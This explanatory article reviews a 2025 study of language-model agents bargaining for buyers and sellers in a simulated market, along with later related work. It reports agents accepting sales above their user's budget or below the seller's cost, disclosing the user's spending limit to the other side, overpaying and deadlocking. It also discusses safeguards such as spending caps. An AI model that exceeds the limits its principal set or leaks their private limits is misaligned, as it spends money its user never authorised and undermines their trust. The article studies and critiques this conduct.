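# The Automated but Risky Game: a study of AI agents negotiating purchases for consumers

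## How the simulated market worked

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, built a simulated market in which one AI system bargains for a shopper, another bargains for a merchant, and no person approves the result. The products, which ranged from electronic devices to cars and houses, were real, as were their list prices, but no money or goods changed hands. The experiment measured how much the price depends on which AI system each side uses, and how often the systems agree to sales that their instructions forbid.

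The buyer and the seller in this market were both language-model agents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one. It becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions, such as a search, a message to a stranger or an order to pay. Someone who delegates a purchase gives the agent a goal and a spending limit in ordinary words, and lets it close the deal without asking again. The limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. A payment service could enforce it with a hard cap, but the simulated market had none, so only the model's compliance kept the buyer agent (the model that bargains for the consumer) within its budget. The seller agent, which bargains for the merchant, had a lowest permitted price that was also set only in its instructions.

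Agents that can complete a purchase reached ordinary shoppers in 2025. OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT that September, starting with US sellers on Etsy, and in November Amazon sued Perplexity, another AI company, to keep its browser agent from shopping on Amazon's site. These agents pay the listed price. Other software haggles for one side, such as FishBargain, a 2025 system cited by Zhu and colleagues that bargains for sellers on an online flea market. Haggling with an agent on each side still seems to happen mainly in experiments, such as *Project Deal*, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic traded real belongings. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, writes that its findings could "eventually" matter to online marketplaces. On the blog Pier39, a developer describes software that lets a shopper's agent haggle with a shop's agent without either revealing its limit. The software's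 directory of participating shops is a single public file.

Shenzhe Zhu of the University of Toronto wrote the paper with Jiao Sun (Google DeepMind), Yi Nian (University of Southern California), Tobin South (MIT), Alex Pentland (MIT and Stanford) and Jiaxin Pei (Stanford). They asked whether different models get different deals for the people they represent, and what can go wrong when models have full authority to close deals. The preprint came out in May 2025. In June, Stanford HAI told general readers in *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that they may need the best agent to negotiate for them. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists the paper twice for 2025. In November, Zhu and colleagues presented the work at the Natural Legal Language Processing Workshop in Suzhou, China, where it takes up one page of the proceedings. A September 2025 revision added "and Benchmarking"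 to the title, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the working paper under that longer name. The revision reworded the abstract and introduction but kept the same 100 products and the same families of models.

### One negotiation, message by message

In the June 2025 version of the paper, the buyer and seller agents each start a negotiation with written instructions that include the product's name, features and retail price. Only the seller agent receives the wholesale cost, an estimate of what the product costs the merchant, and only the buyer agent receives the budget. The seller agent is instructed to get the highest price it can without selling below wholesale cost, and the buyer agent is instructed to get the lowest price it can without exceeding the budget.

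The instructions are short, and Zhu and colleagues did little to tune them because they wanted to see how the models behave with little guidance. The buyer agent's prompt repeats the budget limit three times, once under the tag "IMPORTANT", and adds that the agent should reject any offer above the limit and reply that it cannot afford it. The seller agent's prompt has only one line about the seller's limit and no instruction to refuse offers that break it.

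The paper's body and appendix also differ on the agents' instructions. According to the body, buyer agents should not reveal their budget unless necessary, and seller agents should avoid disclosing the wholesale cost. The full prompts in the appendix contain neither instruction, only a general one against revealing "internal thoughts or strategy". If the models received those prompts as printed, a buyer agent that named its budget broke no explicit rule.

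The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The buyer agent opens. The body of the paper describes an opening that includes a first offer, but the greeting prompt asks only for a short, friendly message that shows interest and asks whether the price is negotiable. The message should also hide the fact that a negotiation assistant wrote it.
2. The seller agent replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that bargains for neither side, reads the reply and extracts the price on offer for the product itself, ignoring warranties and accessories. Where the reply has no clear price, GPT-4o returns "None".
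3. The buyer agent answers. GPT-4o, now working from a different prompt, reads the answer next to the seller agent's latest message and labels it as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue.
4. An acceptance makes that round's extracted price the sale price. A rejection ends the talks without a sale. Otherwise the seller agent replies again, up to a limit of 30 rounds. Talks that reach the limit count as refusals, and Zhu and colleagues also tally them separately as deadlocks.

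Under this procedure, only the buyer agent can end a negotiation. Even after naming its final price, the seller agent must keep responding for as long as the buyer agent continues. A real salesperson would eventually turn to another customer, but these rules allow very long conversations.

The extraction step also has a weakness. If the buyer agent offers $23,000 and the seller agent agrees without repeating the number, the extraction prompt calls for "None", and Zhu and colleagues do not explain which price would stand. They also do not give an error rate for either of GPT-4o's reading tasks. Occasional misreadings would barely change an average price over hundreds of negotiations, but they could matter more for failures that occur in only one or two negotiations in a hundred.

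Zhu and colleagues call the setup a zero-sum game with incomplete information. The information is incomplete because each side lacks a number that the other has. "Zero-sum" means that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which fits the price of a completed sale, since every dollar off goes from merchant to consumer. It fits a failed negotiation less well. When talks collapse even though an acceptable price existed, the merchant loses a profit, the consumer doesn't get the product, and nobody gains what they lost. The buyer agent also had only one seller to deal with and no rival quote in its instructions, whereas a person shopping for a car can usually try another dealer.

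### Products, models and budgets

The dataset contains 100 products in three categories: motor vehicles, electronic devices and real estate. Zhu and colleagues collected retail prices and features from sources such as manufacturers' websites. Wholesale costs are rarely public, so they had GPT-4o estimate them. They prompted it to act as a procurement expert, consider profit margins, materials, packaging and the norms of the product category, and give an estimate with brief reasoning.

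The wholesale cost estimates are the least reliable numbers in the design. The only product that the paper prints in full, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596, exactly 80 percent of retail. That looks more like a rule of thumb than a figure from a dealer's invoice. The idea of a wholesale cost also doesn't fit houses well. Errors in these estimates would change every profit figure, three of the five budgets, and the lowest price that a seller agent following its instructions would accept. They would not change how discounts are calculated, which depends only on the retail price and the sale price.

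The study used nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. Five came from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models were deliberately chosen to differ in ability, and o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest.

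Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, which makes 81 pairings. For the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew 50 of the 100 products at random and ran each pairing once on every product at each of five budgets. This implies 81 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations, or 250 per pairing. Language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a single negotiation is weak evidence about the models in it, and the averages over many products are stronger evidence.

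The five budgets depend on the retail price and the wholesale cost. Applied to the Camry, with the "mid" level taken as the midpoint between the two, they come out like this:

| Budget level | Rule | Camry budget | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | retail price × 1.2 | $32,394.00 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | retail price | $26,995.00 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid | midpoint of retail and wholesale | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
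| Wholesale | wholesale cost | $21,596.00 | $21,596 only |
| Low | wholesale cost × 0.8 | $17,276.80 | none |

The last column shows the bargaining range, which is the set of prices both agents can accept without breaking their instructions. The seller agent knows only the bottom of the range and the buyer agent knows only the top, so each has to guess the other end from the conversation.

At the high budget, the range extends $5,399 above the list price. A buyer agent could pay $30,000 for a $26,995 car and stay within its budget, but it would have failed badly at its other instruction, to get the lowest price possible. At the wholesale budget, the range is a single price that leaves the seller agent no profit. The seller agent may accept that price, since it is forbidden only to sell below cost, but it is also supposed to maximize profit, so a refusal by either agent at this budget is not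 a serious fault.

At the low budget, the buyer agent may spend at most $17,276.80 and the seller agent may accept no less than $21,596. A price of $20,000, for example, breaks both limits. Every possible sale breaks at least one, so the only correct result is no deal. Zhu and colleagues included this budget to test whether agents can turn down a deal. It accounts for 4,050 of the 20,250 negotiations, or a fifth, so a failure rate averaged over all five budgets gives a lot of weight to a situation that real shoppers would not often put an agent in.

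### Scoring a sale

Three measures do most of the work in the results. The price reduction rate is the discount as a share of the retail price:

price reduction rate = (retail price − sale price) ÷ retail price

Profit is the sale price minus the wholesale cost, and the deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in a sale.

Suppose the two agents settle on $25,000 for the Camry. The discount is $1,995, so the price reduction rate is 1,995 ÷ 26,995, or about 7.4 percent. The merchant's profit is 25,000 − 21,596 = $3,404. A seller agent that respects its limit cannot go below $21,596, so the largest permissible discount on this car is 20 percent. The buyer agent has obtained a little over a third of that discount.

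Whether the sale was a success depends on the budget. It is an ordinary purchase under the retail budget, with $1,995 left unspent, but it exceeds the consumer's limit by $704.50 under the mid budget. The discount is 7.4 percent and the profit $3,404 in both cases, so Zhu and colleagues count violations separately. The out-of-budget rate is the share of negotiations that end in a sale above the buyer's budget, and the out-of-wholesale rate is the share that end in a sale below the seller's cost.

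Zhu and colleagues add up each seller model's profit in dollars and divide the total by that of the least profitable model. They use this ratio because prices differ so much between categories, but dividing every total by the same number doesn't reduce the influence of expensive goods. At list price, a million-dollar house with a 20 percent margin adds as much to the total as 37 Camrys, so a model could come out well ahead by doing well on a few houses. The paper's profit rate avoids this problem by averaging the profit on each sale as a percentage of wholesale cost, so a phone and a house count equally. However, it covers only completed sales, so a seller agent that holds out for a high margin and loses most of its customers can still score well.

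One budget in five permits no sale, so a pair of agents that always obeyed their instructions could close at most 80 percent of their negotiations. A pair that also declined to trade at zero profit could close at most 60 percent. A higher deal rate is therefore not always better, and a rate above 80 percent is possible only if agents break their limits.

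## Unequal agents and the price they get

The choice of model made a large difference to prices in the simulated market. The price ranking, with o3 first and GPT-3.5 last, covers both buying and selling, so a model needs a high price reduction rate as a buyer and a low one as a seller to rank well. Newer models have since superseded all nine tested, so the 2025 ranking is little help for choosing an agent now. The size of the gaps and their apparent causes are of more lasting interest.

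The gaps in profit look much larger than the gaps in price, partly because profit is only what remains after wholesale cost. As a seller agent, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much. The Camry's wholesale cost, for example, is 80 percent of its retail price. A seller agent that discounted it by 6 percent would keep 14 percent of the retail price as profit, while one that discounted it by 18 percent would keep 2 percent, a sevenfold difference. If the weaker agent gave a 19 percent discount instead, it would keep 1 percent, and the difference would be fourteenfold. When the weakest model sells close to cost, a small change in its prices greatly changes how many times more profit every other model appears to make.

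Total profit also depends on the number of sales, which a firm price tends to reduce, so the agent that gets the highest price may not earn the most. For example, a seller agent that held out for $26,000 on the Camry would earn $4,404 on each sale, or $132,120 if it closed 30 of 100 negotiations. An agent that settled for $24,000 would earn only $2,404 a sale, but it would make $144,240 if it closed 60 of 100. A dealer with a full lot would prefer the second agent, though someone with a single house to sell might prefer to hold out.

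### Why the seller's model mattered more

Changing the seller's model affected prices much more than changing the buyer's model. The average discount varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

The rules of the simulation may explain some of this, since only the seller agent's stated price counted. GPT-3.5 as a seller also gave away so much of the permissible discount that a better buyer agent could gain little more. The 2.6 points may therefore reflect GPT-3.5's weakness as a seller more than a general pattern among buyer agents.

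### Bargaining skill and general ability

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether models that do well on standard tests bargain well. They gave each model a single score that combined its average discount as a buyer, the share of the list price it preserved as a seller, and its relative profit. They measured each result in standard deviations above or below the average model, then took the mean of the three. They then calculated the correlation between this score and four other facts about the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship.

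| Compared with bargaining score | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge, by multiple choice | 0.93 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.80 |
| Model size | number of parameters | 0.53 |

The correlation with MMLU is high, but it is based on only nine models. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.99 for MMLU. For model size, the interval is about −0.21 to 0.88, which is compatible with no relationship. The four correlations are too imprecise to show that general knowledge matters more to bargaining than mathematics does. Models with high test scores also tend to be newer and better at following instructions, and any of these traits could be the reason they bargain well.

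Model size was more clearly related to bargaining performance within one family. When Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger models generally bargained better. Those models share a design and a generation, unlike the nine in the main comparison, where the correlation between size and performance was weak. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to large but outdated models such as GPT-3.5. They also had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4o-mini's size, which OpenAI has not published.

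Later studies link bargaining results to a model's ability, but also to its developer and training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, found across more than 30 models that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones but also increase the two sides' combined gain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that a model's developer was a better guide than its capability rank to which side gained more. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

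### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues compared seven pairings of models to measure how a gap in capability affects the price. The baseline had DeepSeek-R1 on both sides. In the other six, a weaker model (GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B) replaced DeepSeek-R1 as either the buyer or the seller. The comparison covers the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

The first four columns below come from the paper, with the price changes recalculated from its averages. The last column shows the price change implied by the average discounts, which weight cheap and expensive products equally.

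| Buyer agent | Seller agent | Average discount | Average price | Change in average price | Change implied by discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | baseline | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% | +3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% | +3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% | +1.1% |
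| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% | −12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% | −7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% | −5.5% |

Consumers with weaker buyer agents paid between 1.1 and about 2 percent more than the baseline, and merchants with weaker seller agents received between 6.9 and 14.1 percent less. The paper's term "overpay" is relative to the baseline, and on average these consumers still paid less than the retail price.

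The seller's model also matters more than the buyer's when the opponent is a strong model. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 as the buyer reduced the discount by 3.1 points, while replacing it as the seller increased the discount by 11.2 points. But the seller had more to lose. On a product with a 20 percent margin, the baseline price is about 6 points below the list price and about 14 points above cost. GPT-3.5 therefore lost roughly half of the available room as a buyer and four fifths as a seller, a smaller gap than the raw figures suggest.

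The 14.1 percent is a fall in the sale price, although the paper describes it as a loss of profit and Stanford HAI repeated that description. The fall in profit would usually be much larger. If the average discounts applied to the Camry, the merchant's profit would drop from about $3,750 with DeepSeek-R1 selling to about $715 with GPT-3.5 selling, a fall of 81 percent. The paper does not report profits for these pairings, so these figures are only an illustration, and they depend on GPT-4o's guess at the wholesale cost. A consumer whose agent was GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1 would pay about $840 more for the same car and get half the discount.

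Only expensive real estate could push the average prices to around $1.4 million, so the headline figure of 2 percent mostly describes houses rather than ordinary shopping. When every product counts equally, a consumer with GPT-3.5 pays about 3.3 percent more, which is a better guide to what might happen with a phone or a car. The higher figure also means that GPT-3.5, at least as a buyer, lost proportionally less on expensive products than on cheap ones.

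Comparing only the cases that ended in a deal in all seven pairings makes sense for prices, because otherwise each pairing would have sold a different mix of products. But if a case means one product at one budget, the comparison uses fewer than one in six of each pairing's 250 cases. These are probably the easier ones, with budgets that left room for agreement. The table therefore omits what both sides lose when negotiations fail. The true cost of a weaker agent could be higher or lower than these figures.

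Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison, so it is hard to tell which gaps are larger than chance would produce. If the difference in discount between two pairings typically varied by 5 points from one case to another, the average difference over 39 cases would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 11-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 as sellers would then be much too large to attribute to chance, but the one-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-14B as buyers might be noise. The comparison also uses only one baseline model. Weaker agents might have done better or worse against o3, which bargained better on price than DeepSeek-R1 did.

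### Who would have the stronger agent

Zhu and colleagues argue that unequal access to good models could widen economic inequality. They imagine ordinary consumers using small models on their own devices to bargain with big merchants, whose large models run in the cloud. Losing two percent on one purchase is minor, but over millions of purchases it would move a lot of money from consumers to those merchants.

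The experiment supports the first step of this argument, that the side with the weaker agent tends to get a worse price. It can't show which side would have the weaker agent in practice, because the researchers assigned the models. The argument also depends on the assumptions that richer parties will have the better agents and that poorer parties won't be able to catch up cheaply.

Merchants may have the advantage. A merchant can spread the cost of a good agent over thousands of sales, and the results suggest that a better model is worth more to a seller than to a buyer. A large firm could also train a model on its own sales records. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) add in *Agentic Inequality* that a firm's agents could use hidden information and false scarcity on a scale that human sales staff could not match. They also expect AI companies to reserve better planning and reliability for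 customers who pay for premium tiers. Two consumers could then pay different prices for the same product because one had a better subscription.

But many consumers already use the same models as businesses, and the merchant is not always the richer party. A small shop with a free agent might face a wealthy customer with an expensive one. Stanford HAI raises a similar possibility among firms, that suppliers with fewer resources could lose millions as the largest companies automate their purchasing. In the study's mismatched pairings, sellers had the largest losses. If small merchants ended up with the weak agents, inequality could still grow, but the consumers in the original example would be among those who gain.

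Sharp and colleagues also describe ways the gap could close. The cost of running models has been falling, and a cheap agent may become good enough for most purposes even if the best one keeps an advantage. Widely available consumer agents could also compare shops and flag deceptive prices as well as haggle. The simulation had only one seller, so it could not measure the benefit of comparing shops. For many people, comparing shops could matter more than skill at haggling, because a mediocre negotiator with three quotes may get a better price than an excellent one with only one.

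Whether a weak agent leaves a consumer worse off also depends on the alternative. A consumer with GPT-3.5 pays more than one with DeepSeek-R1, by about 3 percent of the list price, but still pays about 3 percent less than someone who accepts the list price without haggling. That saving would disappear if merchants raised their list prices because they expected haggling. People also differ in how well they bargain, and even a weak agent could help someone who hates to haggle. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which cites the study as early evidence of losses for people with weaker agents, leaves open whether this new inequality is worse than the existing kinds. It adds that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users.

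The same paper discusses two remedies that other researchers have proposed. One is a baseline service, a reasonably good agent that everyone can use. The other is a credential system that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials might protect a consumer from a much stronger seller agent, but they could also shut that consumer out of the shops that use one. The results from mismatched pairings give some support to the baseline service. When the seller was DeepSeek-R1, replacing the GPT-3.5 buyer with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model even in 2025, recovered about two thirds of the lost discount.

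## Broken limits, overpayment and endless bargaining

A weaker agent got its user a worse price, but the user had usually authorized the sale. Some agents failed more seriously by spending money their users did not have, paying more than the list price, or haggling until the simulation stopped them. Zhu and colleagues describe four such failures: broken limits, overpayment, deadlock and early settlement.

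### Broken limits

Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget. It should have replied that it could not afford the phone. Under the study's budget rules, a budget of half the list price must be at or below the wholesale cost, so the seller could not make a profit at that price. The purchase still counts as a good result by price reduction rate alone, since the 10 percent discount beats the 6.11 percent that DeepSeek-R1 averaged against itself.

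The table below gives each model's out-of-budget rate as a buyer and its out-of-wholesale rate as a seller. Each rate is a share of all the model's negotiations in that role (roughly 2,250), including those that ended without a sale.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
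| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

In absolute numbers, GPT-4o-mini overspent about 8 times and Qwen2.5-7B about 265 times.

Buyer agents exceeded their budgets only at the three levels below the retail price. This is limited evidence that they obey higher budgets, because they could only have broken those by paying more than the retail price, or more than 120 percent of it. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary of the study by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives Qwen2.5-7B's overspending rate as 18.7 percent at the mid budget and 20.2 percent at the low one. The model's overall rate of 11.76 percent then implies about 20 percent at the wholesale budget.

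The mid-budget figure is the most worrying of these. Qwen2.5-7B overspent almost one time in five, even though the mid budget, unlike the low one, left room for a price that suited both sides.

According to the paper's text, both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above their budget in over 10 percent of all cases, but its table lists only 6.25 percent for GPT-3.5. The text's figure may cover only the three lower budgets, since 6.25 percent of all negotiations equals 10.4 percent of the negotiations at those budgets.

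Seven of the nine models broke the buyer's limit more often than the seller's, even though the buyer agent's prompt put more stress on its limit. This is probably because the buyer's limit hindered a sale at three budgets, while the seller's limit was hardest to keep when the buyer had very little money. At the low budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5 percent of negotiations. o4-mini sold below cost only at that budget, about 7 times in 450 attempts. GPT-4o had guessed the wholesale costs, but the seller agents received each guess as a firm limit, so the guessing hardly excuses their sales below cost.

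### Overpayment

An agent can waste its user's money without breaking the budget. The overpayment rate is the share of completed sales in which the consumer pays more than the list price. These sales occurred mainly at the high budget, which was 20 percent above retail. GPT-3.5, both Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o-mini overpaid at least occasionally, even though GPT-4o-mini had the best record of staying within budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay.

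In a sample of conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller agent often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer agent told it, and the seller agent then quoted a price close to that number. For example, a buyer agent negotiating for the Camry might disclose its high budget of $32,394, get a quote of $31,000, and accept because it was within budget. It would then pay $4,005 more than the list price, which both agents knew from the start.

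Those buyer agents disobeyed an instruction only if they received the prompt printed in the body of the paper, since the other version has no line against revealing the budget. The Zhu and colleagues project page describes the failure but doesn't include either prompt. If the line was missing, adding it might prevent some overpayment, but if the models had it and failed to follow it, another like it would probably do little. The prompt for the buyer agent's opening message also contains the maximum budget, which a greeting doesn't need.

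Later work suggests that agents commonly disclose their users' limits. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights as agents for people with refund disputes, medical bills, second-hand sales and similar business. Each model negotiated 1,435 scenarios against a scripted opponent. Depending on the model, the agents told the other side their user's limit in 2 to 80 percent of scenarios. Sixteen of the 17 models disclosed the limit more often than they broke it.

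Liu also measured how much disclosing the user's limit worsens the deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at that limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach. A simple rule-based negotiator averaged 0.70. Adding only one sentence that stated the limit reduced its average to 0. For two language models, the same kind of sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 in scenarios that ended in a deal without disclosure. These are worst-case figures, because the scripted opponent offers exactly the disclosed limit and never improves on it. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. Some seller agents in the Zhu study evidently did exploit it.

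### Deadlock

In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, talks that reached the 30-round limit usually did so because the buyer agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller agent had named its minimum. The problem was worst among weaker buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which also overspent the most. When it could not afford a product, it had trouble refusing the deal and leaving, which was the only correct move.

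The harm from a deadlock depends on the budget. At the low budget, the right outcome was no purchase, and a deadlocked buyer agent reached it, but slowly and with a lot of computing. When the budget left room to bargain, a deadlock meant the consumer went without the product and the merchant lost a sale.

The simulation also made deadlocks more likely because the seller agent could not leave. By contrast, Liu's scripted opponent ends the talks from the fifth turn on if the agent makes two proposals in a row that are far outside what the opponent could accept. It did so in 97 percent of scenarios against a rule-based negotiator that never conceded. A stubborn shopping agent in a real market might therefore lose the seller long before round 30.

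### Early settlement

Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount fell as the budget rose, and the gap between the largest and smallest averages was nearly 9 percentage points, or about $2,430 on the Camry. The overpayment is hard to notice because the consumer still gets a discount and stays within budget.

However, the 9-point gap is a poor measure of how hard the agents bargained. Any sale within a low budget requires a large discount. For the Camry, a purchase within the mid budget needs a discount of at least 10 percent, and one within the wholesale budget needs at least 20 percent. Even if all the agents bargained the same way, shoppers with low budgets would get bigger average discounts than shoppers with high budgets, because the low-budget average would exclude sales with small discounts.

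If every sale at the low budget had stayed within that budget, a product like the Camry would have needed a 36 percent discount, and the gap would have been much wider than 9 points. The averages must include sales above budget, or last offers from failed talks, which the paper's discount formula also seems to allow. The fairest comparison would be between the retail and high budgets, since neither forces a discount. Zhu and colleagues describe a downward trend across all the budgets, but the 9-point figure compares the highest and lowest.

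Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that quick concessions are bad for buyers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, they ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, and measured how much of the bargaining range each side captured. The most accommodating buyer captured the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. The seller with the largest share and the highest deal rate opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. An agent that concedes quickly may therefore give up money without improving its chance of a deal.

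### Could misread messages explain the failures?

GPT-4o judged the buyer agents' replies, and its error rate is unknown, so some of the recorded failures may be misreadings. The most damaging error would be a false acceptance. For example, if a buyer agent wrote that $900 sounds reasonable but that it has only $500, and GPT-4o labeled the message an acceptance, the study would record a $900 purchase that the agent never agreed to.

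Even rare misreadings by GPT-4o could produce many out-of-budget purchases. If it misread one buyer message in 200 as an acceptance, about 3 percent of six-round negotiations would end in a false sale. At the three lower budgets, many of those sales would be over budget, which could bring the overall out-of-budget rate close to 2 percent. The rate was 1.69 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.18 percent for GPT-4.1.

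But GPT-4o read the messages of all nine models. If it misread them equally often, false acceptances can't account for much more than 0.36 percent, the lowest rate in the table. Qwen2.5-7B's rate is more than 30 times that. Small models may still write vaguer messages, which GPT-4o misreads more often. The nine models made only about 750 over-budget purchases, so a person could read through them all to check.

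Newer experiments avoid the problem by having agents act through fixed commands. Bergemann and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation a price may be a firm offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their agents can chat freely, but an offer or an acceptance counts only if the agent issues the command for it. Liu's agents also choose from a fixed list of actions, but still agreed to terms worse than their user's limit in 1 to 26 percent of scenarios, with a median of 3 percent across the 17 models. Agents break their limits at similar rates without a judge model, so GPT-4o's errors are unlikely to have created the whole effect.

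The evidence that better bargainers fail less often is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues combined the rates of overspending, below-cost sales, overpayment and deadlock into one risk score and compared it with their score for bargaining ability. The correlation was −0.67, so more capable negotiators tended to fail less often. But it covers only six of the nine models, and with six data points a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.96 to 0.31, so the data are compatible with a very strong link or with none.

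Individual models' overspending rates don't consistently follow their bargaining skill either. o3 was the best negotiator on price but overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, so someone who picks an agent for its bargaining skill can't assume it will respect a budget. In Liu's experiment, larger models within a family tended to represent their users more faithfully, but no trend with size was statistically significant.

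### What safeguards would stop

Since a sentence in a prompt doesn't reliably hold an agent to its limit, the obvious alternative is to enforce the limit in ordinary software. Four simple safeguards match the four failures only partly:

| Safeguard | Broken budget | Overpayment | Deadlock | Early settlement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap in payment software | prevents it | only if the cap is no higher than list price | no effect | no effect | test of a similar check on one model |
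| Check against list price | little effect | prevents it | no effect | no effect | reasoning only |
| Lower limit on rounds | no effect | no effect | shortens it | may make it worse | reasoning only |
| Hiding the true budget from the agent | no effect | may reduce it | no effect | may reduce it | indirect, from tests of disclosure |

Payment companies already offer the first of these. Gilbert + Tobin mention PayOS, a startup whose wallets let a user link a card and cap what an agent may spend. A $500 cap would have blocked the payment for the $900 iPhone, but if the agent had already agreed to the purchase, its user might still face an argument about whether a contract existed. It is safer to run the check before the agent can send an acceptance.

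Liu tested roughly that arrangement. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, code checked every binding step against the authority the user had granted, which eliminated nearly all unauthorized agreements. The agent kept revealing private information as before, because the code did not check its messages. The share of scenarios it handled correctly without any breach did not improve significantly, and adding a checklist of the agent's duties to the prompt made no significant difference to that share either. A stricter set of instructions, taken from another benchmark, reduced the breaches, but the share of talks that ended in agreement fell from 59 to 26 percent.

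A cap can't prevent overpayment or early settlement because it checks only whether a price exceeds a fixed amount. A cap of $32,394 would allow an agent to pay $31,000 for the $26,995 Camry. Lowering the cap to the list price would block that purchase but would still allow one at $26,900, when a more patient agent might have paid $25,000. Software can't catch that kind of overpayment because it doesn't have the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

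The check against list price is easy to do and would probably work well for phones and cars. The list price must come from a source the merchant doesn't control, or the merchant could raise it and then discount it. The check suits houses badly, because buyers in a busy market often have good reason to bid above the asking price.

A limit on rounds needs more care. The simulation already had a limit of 30, which was too high for an agent with nothing left to say. Bergemann and colleagues allowed 10. But they found that the most successful agents were patient, and they cite a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. An agent forced to finish in three rounds might avoid deadlock by settling early. A better rule might be to stop once the seller has repeated the same price two or three times.

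Hiding the true budget from the agent prevents disclosure, because an agent can't reveal a number it doesn't have. A consumer willing to pay $26,995 for the Camry could tell the agent that the budget is $25,000 and leave the real limit in the payment software. But the agent would then turn down an offer of $25,500 that the consumer would have liked. Liu's experiment avoids this by having users set one threshold at which the agent may accept alone and a second, less favorable one that it may accept only after asking, which takes one turn. Some agents accepted offers that required asking without doing so, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2 to 23 percent of scenarios.

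No simple check exists for early settlement, so researchers have tried training agents to avoid it. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate examples of good bargaining. The models' share of the bargaining range roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. The researchers then rewarded the models for their results against a fixed opponent, which restored the deal rate but lost some of the gain in share. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. The researchers recommend an explicit penalty for breaking a limit. An agent trained only on completed sales could well become more likely to overspend.

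Getting competing quotes may help with less effort. In a trial described in MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's*, a buyer agent checks every supplier's credentials, bargains with all the approved ones at once and compares the results before committing. One supplier has the best prices but fails the credential check, and another won't go below $95, which is over the buyer's limit. An agent with several offers has a reason to refuse a price that is merely affordable and to leave a seller who won't lower the price.

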